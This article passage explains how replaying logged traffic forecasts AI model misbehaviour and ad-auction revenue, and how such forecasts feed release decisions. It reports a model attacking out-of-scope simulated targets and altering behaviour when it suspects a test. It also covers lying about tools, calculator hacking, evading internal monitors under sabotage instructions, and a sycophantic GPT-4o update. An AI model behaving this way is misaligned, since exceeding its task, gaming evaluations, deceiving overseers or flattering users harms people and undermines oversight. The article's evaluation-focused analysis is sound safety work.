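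Models are probably still less likely to recognise a test in replay than in scenarios invented by researchers. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra through invented scenarios, 41.1% of samples contained mentions of being tested at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo's scenarios and monitors differ from OpenAI's, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the 9.6% in replay. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its scenarios were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

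A model that recognises a simulation could also behave worse, because it may think its actions have no real consequences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in which other language models simulated all the tool results. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

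Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had recognised the simulation, these results are weaker evidence of what it would do in real use. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. AISI doesn't yet know how much the belief that an environment is simulated influences Astra, so we can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a forecast too low.

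## From a replay estimate to a decision to release

A replay forecast that is too weak to justify a full launch of the new policy can still justify a live trial, because a trial does little harm if the forecast is wrong.

A replay forecast can justify a trial even when it doesn't justify a full launch. Suppose a seller earns 100,000 a day, and replay forecasts a 10% gain from a higher reserve price. The seller thinks the forecast has a 60% chance of being right, and that there is a 40% chance bidders' reactions will turn the gain into a 20% loss. Launching the higher reserve permanently would lose an average of 2,000 a day (0.6 × 10,000 − 0.4 × 20,000). A 30-day trial on 5% of traffic would lose an average of 3,000 in total. If the trial reliably showed which case was true, the seller could launch the higher reserve only if it worked, for an expected gain of 1.8 million over the next 300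 days.

### Four actions and seven gates

Shekhar and Howard propose a formal decision rule for reserve prices. It has seven gates, each of which a policy either passes or fails.

| Gate | What a policy needs to pass |
|---|---|
| Replay | A gain in replayed revenue |
| Later log | A gain and a high rank on later records, without retuning |
| Support | Enough overlap and a large enough effective sample size |
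| Lower limit | A gain even at the low end of the estimate's range |
| Constraint metrics | Sales, clicks and similar quantities within their limits |
| Bidder response | Enough room for bidders to react badly before the gain disappears |
| Live evidence | A live test that deals with bidders' reactions and interference |

The results lead to one of four actions:

- **Launch** if the policy passes all seven gates.
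- **Validate online**, meaning run a live test, if it passes the first six but has no live evidence.
- **Hold** if the evidence is mixed but the team can investigate why.
- **Redesign** the policy, the logging or the measures if a basic measurement or a constraint metric fails.

A policy can't make up for failing one gate by doing very well at another, so even a large gain in replay never replaces live evidence.

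The release rule is less strict about some other gaps. If a team has no later log, the policy automatically passes the gate that uses one, with a note that the evidence is missing. The iPinYou log also has no propensities, so Shekhar and Howard simulated a platform that chose among the shortlisted rules with known probabilities. Their winning rule passed the support and lower-limit gates in this simulation, but that is weak evidence about whether a real platform's log would have enough overlap.

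### Same winner, different action

Shekhar and Howard compared the full decision rule with five simpler ones. Two used the June replay, one with constraint metrics and one without. Two used off-policy estimates, and one used only the October replay. All five picked the same reserve-price policy as the full rule, the one with the 47.7% replayed lift. Shekhar and Howard treat each simpler rule as a recommendation to launch, whereas the full rule recommended a live test.

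This difference was certain from the start. The full rule requires live evidence about the new policy, which no log of the old policy can contain, so none of the 18 candidates could have qualified for launch. The simpler rules, as the paper defines them, always select the winner for launch. The comparison therefore illustrates the full rule's requirements but is not evidence that launching would have failed, because nobody ran the policy live.

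It also doesn't show that the other six gates were useful. A seller who picked the policy with the highest replayed revenue and always tested it live would have made the same choice. To find out whether the gates help, a platform would have to apply them to many policies and check whether those that passed did better in live tests.

The proposed live test starts with 7 to 14 days of shadow logging, which records what the new reserve would have done and the probabilities that a later experiment would use. Next, a switchback test alternates the policies by the hour on each ad exchange for 14 to 28 days, with daily checks of the constraint metrics. The seller would increase the new policy's share of traffic only after both steps. But hourly periods don't keep budgets separate, and bidders may need more than 28 days to adjust, so a policy could pass this test and still perform worse than expected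 later.

### Certified, dominated and unresolved

Live tests are expensive, so a seller also needs to decide which policies deserve one. In their companion paper, Shekhar and Howard calculate a lower and an upper limit for each policy's replayed lift, wide enough to cover all the policies at once. The policy with the highest lower limit is the leader. They then sort the policies into three groups:

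- A **certified** policy has a positive lower limit and passes checks on support and on harm to groups of advertisers, exchanges and regions.
- A **dominated** policy has an upper limit below the leader's lower limit, so even an optimistic estimate puts it behind.
- An **unresolved** policy has too little evidence for either label.

Of 19 policies, including the unchanged reserves, one was certified, one was unresolved and 17 were dominated. The certified policy is the same winner, with a lower limit of 40.7%. The runner-up gained 35.5%, with a lower limit of 28.6%. Its interval should be symmetric, which puts its upper limit at about 42.4%. That is above the winner's lower limit, so the runner-up stays on the shortlist.

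These labels depend on how the analyst measures support. In the main result, a policy's lower limit falls by the share of sales it loses, and the winner lost none. A stricter version counts only records whose bids fall in a band near the new reserve. Only two policies had a positive lower limit with a band of 1 price unit, compared with 18 with a band of 200.

A dominated policy could also perform best live. Raising all low reserves to the median gained only 10.1% in replay, so it was dominated. Suppose bidders' reactions cut replayed revenue by 30% under the winner but by only 3% under this milder policy. The winner's gain would shrink to 3.4% (1.477 × 0.70), and the milder policy would gain 6.8% (1.101 × 0.97). The paper proves a related condition, that one policy's lead in replay must exceed both the estimation error and any difference in how bidders respond. Certification therefore means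 only that a policy is worth testing. A seller that expects strong reactions might also test a milder policy, even a dominated one.

### An example with a language model

A similar approach works for a language model if the developer sets a limit on misbehaviour and has a record of past forecast errors. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it lies about tools in at most 40 of every 100,000 answers, and the replay estimate is 20 per 100,000.

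In the GPT-5.4 study by Williams and colleagues, 19 of the 20 measured rates were less than four times the forecast, and none was below two-thirds of it. Applying those factors to a forecast of 20 gives a plausible range of 13 to 80. The limit falls within that range, so the developer should start with a limited rollout. The table shows how the choice depends on the forecast.

| Forecast per 100,000 | Plausible range | Choice with a limit of 40 |
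|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 to 32 | Release |
| 20 | 13 to 80 | Limited rollout |
| 80 | 53 to 320 | Delay |

The factor of four excludes calculator hacking, whose real rate was 21 times the forecast. With a factor of 21, even if the forecast were 8, the real rate could be as high as 168. Before excluding such an error, the developer should use an unchanged-policy test to check that its cause is gone. The other errors also come from a single release, so the plausible ranges are only rough.

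In the limited rollout, the developer could grade 100,000 real answers. If the grader flagged 29 or fewer, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be just under 40 per 100,000, and the developer could release the model more widely. If the true rate were 20 per 100,000, as forecast, the model would have a 98% chance of passing.

If the true rate were 80 per 100,000, those 100,000 answers would contain about 80 lies. At ChatGPT's reported volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a full release would produce about 2 million lies a day.

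### When the harm is severe and rare

Now suppose the behaviour could kill someone, and the developer accepts at most one case in 10 million answers. If there are no cases in a replay of 200,000 answers, the upper limit on the rate is still about 150 in 10 million, far too high to justify a release.

A limited rollout is no longer a safe compromise either, because it would measure the rate by letting the harm happen. If the true rate were one in a million, ten times the limit, the replay would have an 82% chance of finding no cases, but a rollout to 1% of ChatGPT's traffic would cause about 25 a day.

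The developer should therefore delay the release until it has other evidence or has reduced the risk. It can search for the failure with adversarial tests, add safeguards that block dangerous answers, or restrict the capability to people it has vetted. For GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws, OpenAI required safeguards even for use inside the company. The exploit-development results OpenAI published for Astra reflect a special access level called Daybreak Blue, not the default version.

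### What replay has contributed at OpenAI

In June 2026, OpenAI said that it had used replay to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform safety measures and release decisions. It gave no example of a release that replay had stopped or delayed. It also described its difficult prompts as the tests it used for launch decisions, and warned that occasional large errors made replay less trustworthy for those decisions. If replay forecasts a sharp rise in some misbehaviour, the team may not know whether the model or the simulation is responsible.

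By September, replay had a more prominent place. OpenAI cited fewer serious flags in replayed coding tasks, along with a new set of alignment tests, as evidence that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. But the tests that could block Astra's use inside the company were separate alignment evaluations.

OpenAI keeps adversarial tests partly because replay misses rare failures, and partly because replay estimates how often ordinary use goes wrong, whereas an attacker chooses the prompts and can keep trying. In one set of tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to attack it with malicious instructions hidden in material it read. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 500 times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also runs tests that the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series.

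Adversarial tests can't replace replay either, since a model could become harder to attack and still lie about its tools more often in everyday use.

### What a staged rollout can and cannot do

A staged rollout gives the new policy to a small group first and expands only if the results are good. It provides data the log lacks, such as people's requests to the new model, their replies to its answers, and the real results of its tool calls. For an ad auction, it can show how bidders react, but only if the test runs long enough and keeps budgets separate.

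The first stage can take place inside the company. OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra at first, then made it widely available to staff as a coding agent. After the public release, the company monitored all use of the model with tools for signs of misalignment.

Monitoring after release can catch problems the forecast missed, but it can miss problems too. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

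A developer can withdraw a model within hours or days, but it can't recover data an agent has leaked or reverse a decision someone made on bad advice. A seller can restore its old reserve prices, but advertisers who left may not come back. The size of each expansion should therefore depend on how much harm could occur before anyone notices a problem and stops the rollout.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

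An update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, passed offline tests and a small live test before release, but it made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the released model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's offline tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results from users.

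OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure could affect many people.

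The offline tests were not replays, but the case shows how a forecast can fail on the fifth premise, that the measure captures what matters. The A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and people may rate flattering answers highly. OpenAI had also begun training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had probably made the model more agreeable.

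Live evidence alone would not have prevented this release, because OpenAI already had it from the A/B test. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over concerns like the testers', even when the A/B results look good. In Shekhar and Howard's terms, the testers' doubts would have been a reason to hold.

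Replaying real chats with the updated model would probably have produced sycophantic answers before release, but someone would still have had to check for sycophancy. The 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked for GPT-5.4 a year later don't include sycophancy in general. The closest are reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence, so a model that only praised bad business plans could pass all 20 graders. The open-ended audit or a separate sycophancy test would have to catch the problem. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was adding such a test.
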